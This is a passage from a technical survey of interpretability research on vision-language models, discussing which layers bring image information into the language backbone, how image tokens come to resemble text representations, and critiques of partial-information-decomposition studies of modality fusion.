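For InternVL2-8B, one of the four models included in the average, reliance on the image is 0.23 for ScienceQA and 0.74 for the English version of MMBench. Across 18 benchmarks, this reliance had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the advantage of training the middle layers, in both LLaVA and OneVision. That advantage narrowed or reversed on knowledge-heavy benchmarks such as MMMU, where language damage should have made it larger.

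The correlation adds little to the case for localization, though. If training the outer layers always lost a tenth of what the image contributes, the loss as a share of the whole score would be 0.1 × IR, which grows with reliance on the image. A correlation would therefore appear even if the outer layers learned nine tenths of what the middle layers learn.

When researchers train blocks of layers of equal size, the position of the block has a visible but modest effect. Palacios and colleagues found that training eight neighbouring layers worked best in the early to middle part of both models. Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Bunny-Llama-3-8B-V, another 32-layer model, and also tested eight layers spread evenly through the network.

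| Layers trained | Average over ten benchmarks | Locating a described object |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 62.2 | 50.1 |
| Eight, spread evenly | 61.8 | 48.3 |
| 0–7 | 60.2 | 46.5 |
| 8–15 | 60.5 | 48.2 |
| 16–23 | 59.5 | 43.1 |
| 24–31 | 57.3 | 39.9 |

Layers 8 to 15 were the best of the four blocks, but barely ahead of the first eight layers. The evenly spread layers beat every block on average. Depth mattered more for locating an object, where the last block was more than eight points behind layers 8 to 15.

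Wang and colleagues also took a fully tuned LLaVA and restored the original Vicuna weights in eight layers at a time. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the correct text better. On questions about documents, it was 30.6 for the tuned model, 32.4 with layers 8–15 restored and 175.1 with all layers restored. By this measure, the changes that tuning made to layers 8–15 were not essential. Perplexity may be too insensitive to show their importance, however, since Yuan and colleagues found that it changes relatively little even when a model receives no image.

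Switching layers off shows their importance more clearly than leaving them untrained. The developers of Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, which takes in images through cross-attention, never changed the weights of its language model during image training. When Palacios and colleagues kept only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65, the model scored 103.5% of its normal result. When they kept only those outside this range, it scored 39.5%. The range is wide, but the difference is far larger than the 2.4 and 5.2 points in the tuning experiments. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that trained models depend on the middle layers to bring image information into the text, but considerably weaker evidence that those layers must be trained to do so.

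## Comparing image representations with text representations

According to *LatentLens*, image tokens already resemble text when they enter the backbone, but other studies find the resemblance only in much later layers. Neo and colleagues, for example, could best identify objects with the logit lens at an average relative depth of about 0.78. The findings differ largely because the studies measure resemblance in different ways.

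Most of them use cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. Researchers must also choose which text vectors to compare with the image tokens, which layer those vectors come from, and how much similarity counts as a match.

### Text features that fit only in later layers

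Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a model for this comparison. They joined CLIP to Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, and trained only a linear connector. Because Gemma's weights didn't change, they could study its image tokens with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the text-only model. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, tends to respond to one kind of content, which a short description summarises.

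At each layer $\ell$, Venhoff and colleagues applied that layer's autoencoder to the $N$ image tokens and computed

$$E_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert v_i^{\ell}-\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(v_i^{\ell})\big\rVert_2^2,\qquad S_\ell=\frac{1}{D\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert z_i^{\ell}\big\rVert_0$$

where $v_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of image token $i$, $z_i^{\ell}$ holds the strength of each feature for that token, $D$ is the number of features, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. A low $E_\ell$ means that text features can rebuild the image state, and a low $S_\ell$ means that a few of them are enough. For 1,000 images, they also took the three features that responded most strongly and asked GPT-4o whether any description closely matched something in the picture.

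All three measures levelled off around layer 18, a relative depth of 0.69. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the language model's features in earlier layers.

The reconstruction error is weak evidence for this because it depends on the length of the vectors. *LatentLens* reports that image vectors in other backbones are often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors. If an image vector is ten times as long as a text vector and the autoencoder misses the same proportion of both, the squared error is 100 times as large for the image. Long vectors can also activate more features, which raises $S_\ell$.

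The test of feature descriptions is less vulnerable to this problem, but it has another limitation. The autoencoder for layer 1 contains only the features of text at layer 1, where the model is still assembling words. An image token that resembled text from layer 12 would match few of them. Applying the layer-12 autoencoder to image tokens at layer 1 would show whether they are unlike text altogether or only unlike text at layer 1.

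The model was also weak. It scored 39.6 on GQA, about what LLaVA-1.5-7B scores without an image, although its 72.6% accuracy on POPE shows that it could detect objects.

### Matching image tokens to words in context

*LatentLens* removes the restriction to a single layer. The method runs nearly three million short descriptions of image regions through the same backbone and stores the hidden states of their words at eight depths: layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24, and two layers near the end. It then searches all the stored states for those closest to an image token:

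$$\underset{(j,\,t,\,\ell)}{\mathrm{top\text{-}5}}\;\cos\!\big(h_i^{\ell'},\,r_{j,t}^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{\ell'}$ is the state of image token $i$ at layer $\ell'$, and $r_{j,t}^{\ell}$ is the state of word $t$ in description $j$ at layer $\ell$. The layers $\ell'$ and $\ell$ can differ. For example, a patch showing a clock on a tower may match the word "clocks" in a description of a stone tower.

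The main experiments combined three backbones (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three vision encoders, training only the connector. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five nearest words fitted the patch, and agreed with human judgements in 84.4% of cases. Averaged over layers, 68% of image tokens had a fitting word across these nine models and six existing ones. Comparing the same tokens with the vocabulary's stored input vectors gave 32%, and the logit lens gave 24%.

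In almost all of the nine trained models, the nearest word in context fit between 60% and 85% of tokens at every layer, including the input. The logit lens gave a fitting word for less than 25% of tokens in the early layers. The two methods also measure slightly different things. When a picture contained the written word "couch", the nearest word in context was "couch", but the logit lens gave "potato", a plausible next word.

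The text states closest to an image token often came from a deeper layer than the token itself, which *LatentLens* calls the mid-layer leap. When OLMo-7B was paired with the SigLIP encoder, image tokens at the input were mostly closest to text from layer 8. From layer 8 onwards, image tokens were closest to text from their own layer. With Qwen2-7B and the same encoder, the closest text came from layer 16 regardless of the image token's layer. These layer numbers are approximate because the search covered only eight layers, so "layer 8" could mean any layer between 4 and 16. All six existing models also showed the leap, although in Qwen2-VL-7B it reached only layer 4.

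The share of tokens with a fitting word is probably somewhat too high. GPT-5 also accepted words for related ideas or for things elsewhere in the picture, and these made up about a third of the accepted matches. A model whose connector had trained for only 100 steps scored 12%, so GPT-5 didn't accept everything. But a model trained only to identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image scored 38%, with GPT-5 repeatedly accepting the same few general words, such as "background".

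Measurements taken during training give better evidence that the resemblance starts at the input. After 1,000 of 12,000 training steps, 67% of image tokens in the first two layers tested had a fitting word, compared with 17% in the deeper layers. By step 6,000, the figure was about 75% in all the layers tested. Since the backbone was frozen, the connector must have learned to produce vectors that already resembled words in context, so the backbone did not have to gradually make them more like text.

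The layer that the nearest text comes from is harder to interpret than the words themselves, because hidden states from one layer often share a large common component. If that component in layer 16 of Qwen2 happens to point towards the image tokens, text from layer 16 could be nearest in every comparison without having the most similar content. *LatentLens* found no systematic sign that a few extreme dimensions dominate the similarities, but a component spread over many dimensions could have the same effect. Subtracting each layer's average state before the search would test this.

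### Creating an image from a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, do subtract such averages. They ask whether the hidden state of a word contains enough visual information to create a picture of what it means. For a word $w$ at layer $\ell$, they take its hidden state $a_\ell(w)$ and subtract the average over 100 other words, $b_\ell^{\text{text}}$. For an image $I$, they subtract the average patch state of a plain grey image from each patch state $p_i$ and combine the results:

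$$\mathrm{rep}_\ell(w)=a_\ell(w)-b_\ell^{\text{text}},\qquad \mathrm{rep}_\ell(I)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(p_i-b_\ell^{\text{grey}}\big)$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are larger for patches near the centre and patches that already resemble the word. The method starts from a grey image and adjusts it for 600 steps to maximise the cosine similarity between $\mathrm{rep}_\ell(I)$ and $\mathrm{rep}_\ell(w)$.

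The optimisation could produce a meaningless pattern that happens to give the right vector in this one model. To discourage that, the method builds the image from coarse and fine components together and adds random shifts and noise. Wybitul and colleagues then prompted GPT-5, which had no part in the optimisation, to describe the image in one word. If its answer matches the concept, optimising towards the word's hidden state must have produced real visual content.

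Researchers tested over 100 concepts at seven of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of animals, about 70% of seasons, 50% of activities and 30% of celebrations when the question named the category, such as "What animal is in the image?" The result for seasons is less impressive with this hint, because there are only four to choose from. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5.

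Famous people, nationalities and tasks for language models, such as "translating", produced almost no recognisable images at any layer. This doesn't prove that their representations are unaligned, since the optimisation may have failed to find a suitable image. Some of the successful images show the written word instead of the thing itself. Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many do this, so part of the early alignment may be between a word and an image of that word.

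Recognition fell almost to zero at layers 15 and 20, then partly recovered to about 15–25% for animals, celebrations and cities at layers 25 and 30. A test on ordinary images showed a similar drop. Between about layers 15 and 22, the word states for "apple" and "orange" were closer to white noise than to photographs of either fruit. But this was true only when Wybitul and colleagues averaged all the patches. When they used the patch closest to the word, photographs of apples still matched "apple" better than "orange" in those layers.

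The weights used in the synthesis may therefore have contributed to the collapse. For two patches equally far from the centre, with similarities $s_1$ and $s_2$ to the word, the ratio of the weights is

$$\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2}=e^{(s_1-s_2)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature setting. At layers 15 and 20 it was 0.5, so a patch with similarity 0.5 received only 1.5 times the weight of one with similarity 0.3. At layer 1, $\tau$ was 0.005, and almost all the weight would go to the better patch. Wybitul and colleagues found that the collapse persisted with a plain average and concluded that the weighting was not responsible, but at layers 15 and 20 the weighted sum was already close to an average. Layers 10 and 25 used the same setting and did better, so the temperature can't be the whole cause.

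InternVL3-8B showed no collapse when the experiment was repeated on animals. The dip in Gemma is therefore poor evidence that image and text representations separate again in the middle layers of vision-language models in general.

### Closer than a mismatched caption

The semantic hub hypothesis predicts the opposite, that the middle layers are where different kinds of input come together. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, test it with a relative criterion. If $M(x)$ is the hidden state for an image, $M(y)$ the state for its caption and $M(u)$ the state for an unrelated caption, a shared representation should satisfy

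$$\cos\big(M(x),M(y)\big)>\cos\big(M(x),M(u)\big)$$

Researchers compared the representations of 1,000 photographs with those of their captions in LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B. At each layer, they subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs from that of matching pairs. Matching pairs were more similar in both models, although neither model's training directly rewards this similarity.

The logit lens gave a more mixed result. For images of a single plain colour, the word closest to LLaVA's image tokens was the colour's name at most a little over 20% of the time. LLaVA's image patches matched the label of the object they showed much better than a random label, but Chameleon's matched it better at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

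Wu and colleagues also changed Chameleon's image states to test whether its answer would change. They showed the model an image containing two colours and, from a chosen layer onwards, replaced the states of one colour's patches with a vector made by subtracting the old colour's output word vector from the new colour's. They counted a success only if the model then named both the new colour and the unchanged one, which rules out a general bias towards saying the new word. At the best layer, the intervention succeeded in over 80% of 48 cases.

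The result shows that later layers can use a word vector at an image position as if it were visual information. It is weaker evidence that Chameleon normally represents colours in this form, because the edit held the states fixed in every later layer.

### How the comparison determines the depth

A further measure comes from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, who paired images with texts carrying the same information, such as a picture of several objects and a list of their names. For each image token, they found the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer, then averaged:

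$$A_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos\big(v_i^{\ell},t_j^{\ell}\big)$$

where $v_i^{\ell}$ and $t_j^{\ell}$ are the states of image token $i$ and text token $j$. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, this average rose slowly and became high only in the later layers.

The table compares the methods.

| Work | Text used for comparison | Layer of the text | What counts as alignment | Where it appears |
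|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Output vectors of the vocabulary | Output | The object's name scores highest | Best at about 0.78 of the depth |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Features learned from text | Same as the image | Low error, few features, fitting descriptions | About layer 18 of 26 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | A text with the same information | Same as the image | High average similarity | Later layers |
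| Wu and colleagues | Captions | Same as the image | Closer than an unrelated caption | Intermediate layers |
| *LatentLens* | Words in descriptions | Any of eight | One of the five nearest words fits | From the input |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Single words, minus an average | Same as the image | GPT-5 recognises the synthesised image | Layer 1 for some concepts |

A simple calculation shows how one pair of vectors can look aligned or unaligned. Suppose an image state is $m_I+c$ and a word state is $m_T+c$, where $c$ is the content they have in common, $m_I$ is shared by all image tokens and $m_T$ by all text tokens. Let $c$ have length 1, let $m_I$ and $m_T$ have length 3, and let all three be perpendicular. Then

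$$\cos(m_I+c,\;m_T+c)=\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{3^2+\lVert c\rVert^2}=\frac{1}{10}$$

Subtracting both shared components raises the similarity to 1. For a word whose content is unrelated and perpendicular to all the other components, the similarity is 0 with or without the subtraction. A search for the nearest word therefore finds the right one, and the synthesis method would find a perfect match, but a study that looks for high raw similarity would report almost none. If a later layer shortened the shared components to length 1, the raw similarity would rise to 0.5 without any new information about the image.

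Real vectors are messier, but the reported similarities follow this pattern. In *LatentLens*, similarities to the nearest word at layer 16 clustered around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4 in several models, and they typically increased with depth. The nearest word can be the right one many layers before its similarity is high.

The layer-1 result for Gemma and the mid-layer leap can both be true. One method showed a match with text at layer 1, and the other showed that text from layer 8 or 16 is closer. An image token can share some content with a word at layer 1 and still be closer to the same word at layer 8, where the model has added the word's meaning in context. Even the vocabulary's stored input vectors gave a fitting word for 34–62% of image tokens in the OLMo models, though for fewer than 20% in the Qwen2 models.

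The studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. For many common things, image tokens resemble the right words from the input onwards. They become more similar to the text representations at the same layer later in the model. This second kind of similarity could matter more for the answer, because each layer's weights were trained to process the text representations at that layer.

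### Moving late image states to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether this late alignment lowers accuracy. They asked the three models five kinds of question, using either an image or an equivalent text. The questions involved counting objects, doing arithmetic, finding a colour by its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. The models usually did better with text.

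They first looked for the parts of each model that produce the answers. For every task, they selected the smallest set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that explained over 80% of the model's performance, and called this set a circuit. Image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. The overlap was close to zero at the positions holding the image or text, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position.

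Exchanging the question or last-position components between the image and text circuits had little effect on performance, but exchanging the components that processed the image and the text reduced performance to the level obtained with random components. These results agree with the prediction from text-only models that the late layers prepare an answer in much the same way for any kind of input, although the models often use different components to do so.

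Nikankin and colleagues hypothesise that image tokens become similar to text only after the relevant information has passed from them to the question tokens. To make the later image states available to earlier layers, they used back-patching. They ran the model once, saved the image states from the second half of the network, then ran it again with those states in place of the ones in an earlier layer. They tried many pairs of source and destination layers, moving the states of one, three or five layers at a time, and chose the best setting.

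Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The table gives the gains in percentage points for three of the five tasks.

| Model | Colour by position | Facts about people and landmarks | Mood of a scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 4.0 | 2.4 | 17.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.5 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

Pixtral's gain of 17.8 points substantially raises the average, which would be about 3.7 without it. Choosing the best setting also favours positive results. A model with 28 layers has 13 possible source layers, 15 destination layers and three window sizes, or up to 585 combinations. Gains of less than a point could easily come from choosing the best of these, unless the researchers made that choice on separate examples.

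Back-patching also gives the image more processing, because its states pass through some layers twice. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions too and found smaller gains in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but the models were already more accurate on text, so they had less room to improve. A better test to distinguish the two explanations would give image states a second pass without making them more like text.

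### Facts about people and landmarks

Recognising an image's subject late should do the most harm on factual questions. When the prompt contains a landmark's name, the model can begin retrieving its country once it has assembled the name, which takes only a few layers for most words split into several tokens. When the prompt contains a photograph instead, the model must first recognise the landmark, and if the image tokens hold its identity only in late layers, too few layers may remain to retrieve the country.

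Back-patching improved results on such questions by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, although it should help most there because it gives recognised entities more layers in which to trigger recall. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that identifying the entity may require better processing at the question tokens. This would explain why moving image states alone does little, and it counts against the simple view that the image tokens hold the identity but only in layers too late for recall.

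The mid-layer leap is consistent with this difficulty, because resembling a meaningful word is much less demanding than identifying an individual. The texts used in *LatentLens* describe regions of everyday photographs, such as the door of a pickup truck. A patch from a portrait can match "man" or "face" in these texts without encoding the man's name or birthplace. Wybitul and colleagues could not create recognisable famous people at any layer, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

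Image tokens may not need fewer layers just because they start with a mid-layer meaning. In OLMo-7B with SigLIP, image tokens resemble text from layer 8 when they enter the backbone, and they still resemble it when they reach layer 8, so the layers in between seem to have advanced them very little. Those same layers turn a written name into a representation of a particular person. By the middle of the network, the name's representation may already include facts about that person, while the portrait's still represents a man's face.

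Running the *LatentLens* search on portraits and landmarks, using texts that name them, would show in which layers their identities appear. If the correct name became the nearest match only in late layers, and the model answered more accurately for photographs where the name appeared earlier, the delay would convincingly explain the failures. If the name never appeared at the image tokens, the search would have to cover the question tokens and the last position instead.

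## Measuring what each modality contributes at each layer

Removing the image or blocking attention to it shows whether an answer depends on the image, but not whether the image supplied the answer by itself or was useful only in combination with the question. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition to separate such cases. Two studies from 2026 apply it to vision-language models layer by layer. One concludes that the models translate the image into language and do very little joint processing, while the other concludes that they combine image and text decisively in the last layer.

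### Four kinds of information

The mutual information between an input and an answer is the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that comes from knowing the input. Let $V$ be the image, $L$ the question and $Y$ the answer. The decomposition has four parts, none of them negative: redundant information $R$, which either input gives, information $U_V$ unique to the image, information $U_L$ unique to the question, and synergy $S$, which only the two together give. They satisfy

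$$\begin{aligned}
I(V;Y) &= R + U_V\\
I(L;Y) &= R + U_L\\
I(V,L;Y) &= R + U_V + U_L + S
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about photographs of a lamp, which is on in half of them. If the question is always "Is the lamp on?", the image determines the answer. If the wording of the question always reveals the answer, either the image or the wording is enough. If the question is "Is the lamp on?" half the time and "Is the lamp off?" the other half, the answer is the exclusive-or of the two inputs, so yes and no are equally likely given only the lamp's state or only the wording.

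| Answer | $I(V;Y)$ | $I(L;Y)$ | $I(V,L;Y)$ | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the image | 1 | 0 | 1 | $U_V = 1$ |
| Given by both inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | $R = 1$ |
| Exclusive-or of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | $S = 1$ |

The decomposition distinguishes all three cases. Removing the image would not separate the first from the third, because it would ruin the answers in both. It would not harm the answers in the second, even though the image there contains the whole answer.

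Less clear-cut cases need a further definition, because there are three equations for four unknowns. If each input alone gives 1 bit and both together give 2, there may be one unique bit on each side, or one redundant bit and one synergistic bit. The equations determine only the difference $S - R$, as Barrett (2014) points out in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*. A simple rule sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(V;Y)$ and $I(L;Y)$, but this gives the second result even if the answer just lists two unrelated bits, one from each input. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's original measure, which takes a similar minimum for each possible answer, doesn't fully capture redundancy either.

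### From image-unique to language-unique information

*How Vision Becomes Language*, the February 2026 study, covers LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six types of GQA question, with at least 900 correctly answered questions per type. At each layer, $V$ is the average hidden state of the image tokens and $L$ is the average hidden state of the question tokens. The method compresses both averages and passes them through a trained invertible network that makes their distribution roughly Gaussian. It then calculates mutual information from correlations and redundancy from the minimum rule.

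The trajectories were similar for all six types. Image-unique information was highest at layer 0 or 1 and declined with depth. Language-unique information rose a little, fell to a low near layer 13, then rose sharply from about layer 19 to about 82% of the total at the final layer. That share ranged from 48% for questions about an object's category to 97% for questions about location. Synergy stayed below 15% of the total at every layer. LLaVA-1.6 gave nearly the same curves, with the sharp rise starting one layer earlier. The study calls this pattern modal transduction, in which the model turns visual evidence into language representations and then reasons with them.

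The general order agrees with the knockout experiments, in which image content moves to the question tokens before it reaches the last position. But part of the decline in the image tokens follows from the causal mask, because image tokens that receive nothing from the question can't gain information about the answer from one layer to the next. The late surge in the question tokens is also hard to connect with the model's decision, because their content after the final layer can't affect the answer.

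The size of the numbers raises doubts. The total for questions about relations is 20.11 bits, enough to single out one of about a million equally likely answers. The study defines its target as a discrete label in one place and as the score of the correct answer in another. A continuous score could in principle carry that many bits, but the decomposition would then describe the model's confidence instead of its choice of answer. The study also advises caution about absolute values.

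The published parts also don't follow from the stated rule. If $R$ is the smaller of the two mutual informations, the weaker source has no unique information. Yet for questions about attributes, the table gives 14.18 language-unique bits and 2.01 image-unique bits. The abstract reports final synergy below 2%, but the table shows 2.5% to 11% for every question type in LLaVA-1.5.

### Blocking the route from image to question

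To test the account, the study blocked attention from the question tokens to the image tokens at all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. It predicted three increases at the final layer. Image-unique information should rise because it stays at the image tokens, synergy because the model must use the two sources jointly, and the total because this is less efficient. The table shows the observed changes in percent.

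| Question type | Image-unique | Synergy | Total | Language-unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a relation | +18.1 | +25.9 | +8.6 | +7.7 |
| Logic about objects | +7.7 | +9.8 | +4.1 | +3.8 |
| Location | 0 | +25.2 | +10.0 | +9.5 |
| Comparing attributes | −86.3 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Choosing an attribute | +6.0 | −5.0 | −2.1 | −3.3 |
| Choosing a category | +4.5 | −3.9 | −0.9 | −2.7 |

All three predicted shifts appear for only two of the six question types. The study explains the exceptions after the fact, for instance by citing the high redundancy of category questions, which would give the model another source for the same information. Some of the changes are too small to interpret. The intact model's synergy for category questions is 3.30 bits in one table and 3.50 bits in another, a larger difference than the knockout caused.

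The last column is the strongest evidence against the account. With this attention blocked everywhere, the question tokens can contain almost nothing about the image. If language-unique information were mostly translated visual evidence, it should have fallen sharply, but it fell by at most 3.3% and rose for three types.

The wording of the questions is a likelier source. Suppose a dataset has 256 equally common answers and each question names two of them, as in "wood or metal?" The question then supplies 7 of the 8 bits needed, and the image can add only the last one. A language-unique share above 80% is therefore possible even if the question tokens contain no visual content, at least for question types that list their options.

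### A spike of synergy at the final layer

The March study, *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026), is much broader, covering 26 models and four sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Here $V$ and $L$ are averages of the image and text vectors at the input, and $Y$ is the model's own prediction, correct or not. To measure what one input provides by itself, Xiu and colleagues replaced the other input's vectors with random noise of the same mean and spread.

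Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens to obtain a prediction after every layer, on MMBench and on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions. Synergy appeared in the middle-to-late layers, often declined, and then rose sharply at the final layer. Language-unique information grew until the second-to-last layer and dropped sharply at the last. They interpret this as a phase of building language representations followed by a decisive fusion of image and text at the end.

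They planned to analyse six models but left out Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B because the logit lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions for them. In a third, InternVL3-2B, language-unique information kept rising through the last layer and the final fusion was missing. Only the other three models showed the full pattern, and two of them are versions of LLaVA-1.5. The two omitted models still answer questions about images, so the lens must have missed some of their computation.

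In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 20 models to check the March findings and broadly confirmed them, including those across layers. But they used the same estimator, the same averaging and similar noise, so their check would share most flaws of the method.

### Why the two studies disagree about synergy

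The difference between the estimators probably doesn't explain the conflicting results. For given values of mutual information, the minimum rule makes redundancy as large as possible. Because those values also fix $S - R$, the rule makes synergy as large as possible too, yet the February study, which used this rule, is the one that found little synergy.

Xiu and colleagues used BATCH, an approximate method from *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023). BATCH considers all joint distributions that preserve each input's relation to the answer, and searches for the one in which the two inputs together give the least information about the answer. Synergy is the amount by which the information in the real data exceeds this minimum. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested BATCH on artificial data in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian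 Distributions*. When all the information was synergistic and totaled 0.56, BATCH estimated the synergy at only 0.15. This suggests that BATCH is more likely to underestimate synergy than to overestimate it.

The choice of sources matters more. Suppose a model answers the exclusive-or question about the lamp by moving the lamp's state to the question tokens and computing the answer there. The table shows the result each method would give in an ideal case.

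| State of the computation | Sources are the current image and question tokens (February) | Sources are the original inputs (March) |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens hold the lamp's state, question tokens the wording | 1 bit of synergy | 0 bits |
| Question tokens also hold the answer | 1 language-unique bit | 0 bits |
| The logit lens can read the answer at the last position | 1 language-unique bit | 1 bit of synergy |

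Once the question tokens hold the answer, the February method counts the fused information as language. The March method still counts it as synergy, because it defines synergy in terms of the inputs, but detects it only when the lens can decode it. The model may therefore have fused image and text even where the February study finds low synergy, and may have done so before synergy rises in the March study.

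Xiu and colleagues isolate the image by replacing the text with noise, which raises their synergy estimates. The noise also replaces the answer options, and without them a letter such as "B" has no meaning. In one of their worked examples, all four models gave each letter a probability of 0.25 when only the image was intact. On lettered questions, almost any contribution from the image will therefore look synergistic. Xiu and colleagues also report, as validation, that models with more synergy on MMBench lost more accuracy without the image (a rank correlation of 0.81). This is less surprising given that synergy on such a test is close to a measure of dependence on the image.

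Fang and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiments, on models that process video and sound, by keeping the instruction intact in every run and decomposing only what the video and sound add. They found little synergy between video and sound, even for questions designed to need both. High synergy between image and question may therefore arise mostly because a model needs the question to answer it.

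### Late readability and late fusion

The logit lens can make a change of format look like fusion of image and text. For example, the hidden state at some layer may already contain the answer $y = \pm 1$ along a direction $u$, so that $h = h_0 + y\,u$. If $E\,u = 0$, where $E$ is the output matrix, the lens gives the same prediction for both answers, and the measured information is zero. If the final layer only rotates $u$ into a direction that affects the logits, the measure rises by a full bit, even though the layer has not combined image and text any further.

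There is good evidence that something like this happens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Palacios and colleagues could read the correct option at much earlier layers with a linear probe than with the logit lens. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the model kept its full MMBench score without image tokens in the second half of its layers. The final layer could still combine visual content that other positions had already absorbed, but these results make a decisive fusion there unlikely.

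A safeguard in the March method can make such a jump sharper. If a model gives the answer options a combined probability below 0.3, Xiu and colleagues replace its prediction with equal probabilities for every option. Suppose the lens gives four options 0.20, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02 at one layer. The sum is 0.29, so each option becomes 0.25. If the first option rises to 0.21 at the next layer, the sum reaches 0.30, and rescaling gives that option 0.70. Xiu and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 hardly changed the results, but they tested this on final outputs, where capable models usually give a valid letter. Fang and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a gradual adjustment.

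Xiu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 and found that synergy stayed negligible in the first phase, which trained only the connector, then rose during visual instruction tuning. They conclude that the model learns to fuse image and text in the second phase. But language-unique information was also close to zero in the first phase, even though the model's language component, Vicuna, was already capable. The model may not yet have been replying with a letter, in which case part of the rise in synergy reflects learning the answer format.

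### Combining the decomposition with interventions

One quantity is independent of the dispute over definitions. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives

$$I(V,L;Y) - I(L;Y) = U_V + S$$

which is what the image adds once the question is known. It doesn't separate synergy from image-unique information, but it has the same value under every definition of redundancy.

Training a classifier for each layer at the last position would also avoid the logit lens. The classifier would predict the model's final answer from the hidden state, and its advantage over a classifier that has only the question would estimate how much the image has contributed so far. Like any probe, this would not show whether later layers use that information, and Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures are correlational. To narrow that down, researchers could remove the image tokens from one layer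 onwards and repeat the measurement in the layers above. If the contribution kept growing as usual, those layers would be using visual information already moved to the text tokens. If it stopped growing, they must normally use the image tokens directly.

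## Models that take in images differently

In most of the models examined so far, developers trained the backbone on text and then attached a vision encoder. The reported stages could therefore be specific to this design. The backbone may keep the stages it had as a text model, and image tokens may need little processing in the early layers only because an encoder has already processed them. Changing the backbone alone shifted the ranges that Yu and Lee found, but some models differ much more. Some have no encoder, some supply the image to many layers separately, and some learned to produce both images and text from the start.

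### Without a vision encoder

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma-4 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model that has no vision encoder. The model divides an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, converts each patch into an image token with one matrix multiplication, and adds information about the patch's coordinates. This step uses 35 million parameters, while the encoder in the larger Gemma 4 models has 550 million. Google DeepMind trained the 12B model from scratch on text, images and audio. The model scores 88.4 on InfographicVQA, a set of questions about text-rich graphics, close to the two larger models' scores of 89.3 and 92.0.

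In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the early layers of encoder-free models take over the work of an encoder. They studied Gemma-4 12B, which has 48 layers, and Inkling-Small, a 42-layer model from Thinking Machines Lab that passes 40-by-40-pixel patches through a small four-layer network.

A vision encoder normally processes an image without access to the question. If the early backbone layers do the same, the image states there should be nearly the same whatever the text. In LLaVA-1.5, the causal mask guarantees this at every layer because the image comes before the question. In Gemma's usual layout, the text comes before the image, so the image tokens can attend to it from layer 1. If the text doesn't affect them, that must be a result of training.

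Harwath and colleagues paired 797 photographs with blank text, a matching caption or captions of other photographs. They compared the resulting image states using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of $X$ be the states of a set of images under one condition, and let the rows of $Y$ be the states of the same images under the other. After subtracting the average of each column,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

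where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of states is a rotated or uniformly rescaled version of the other, and 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated. It is high when images that are close together under one condition are also close together under the other.

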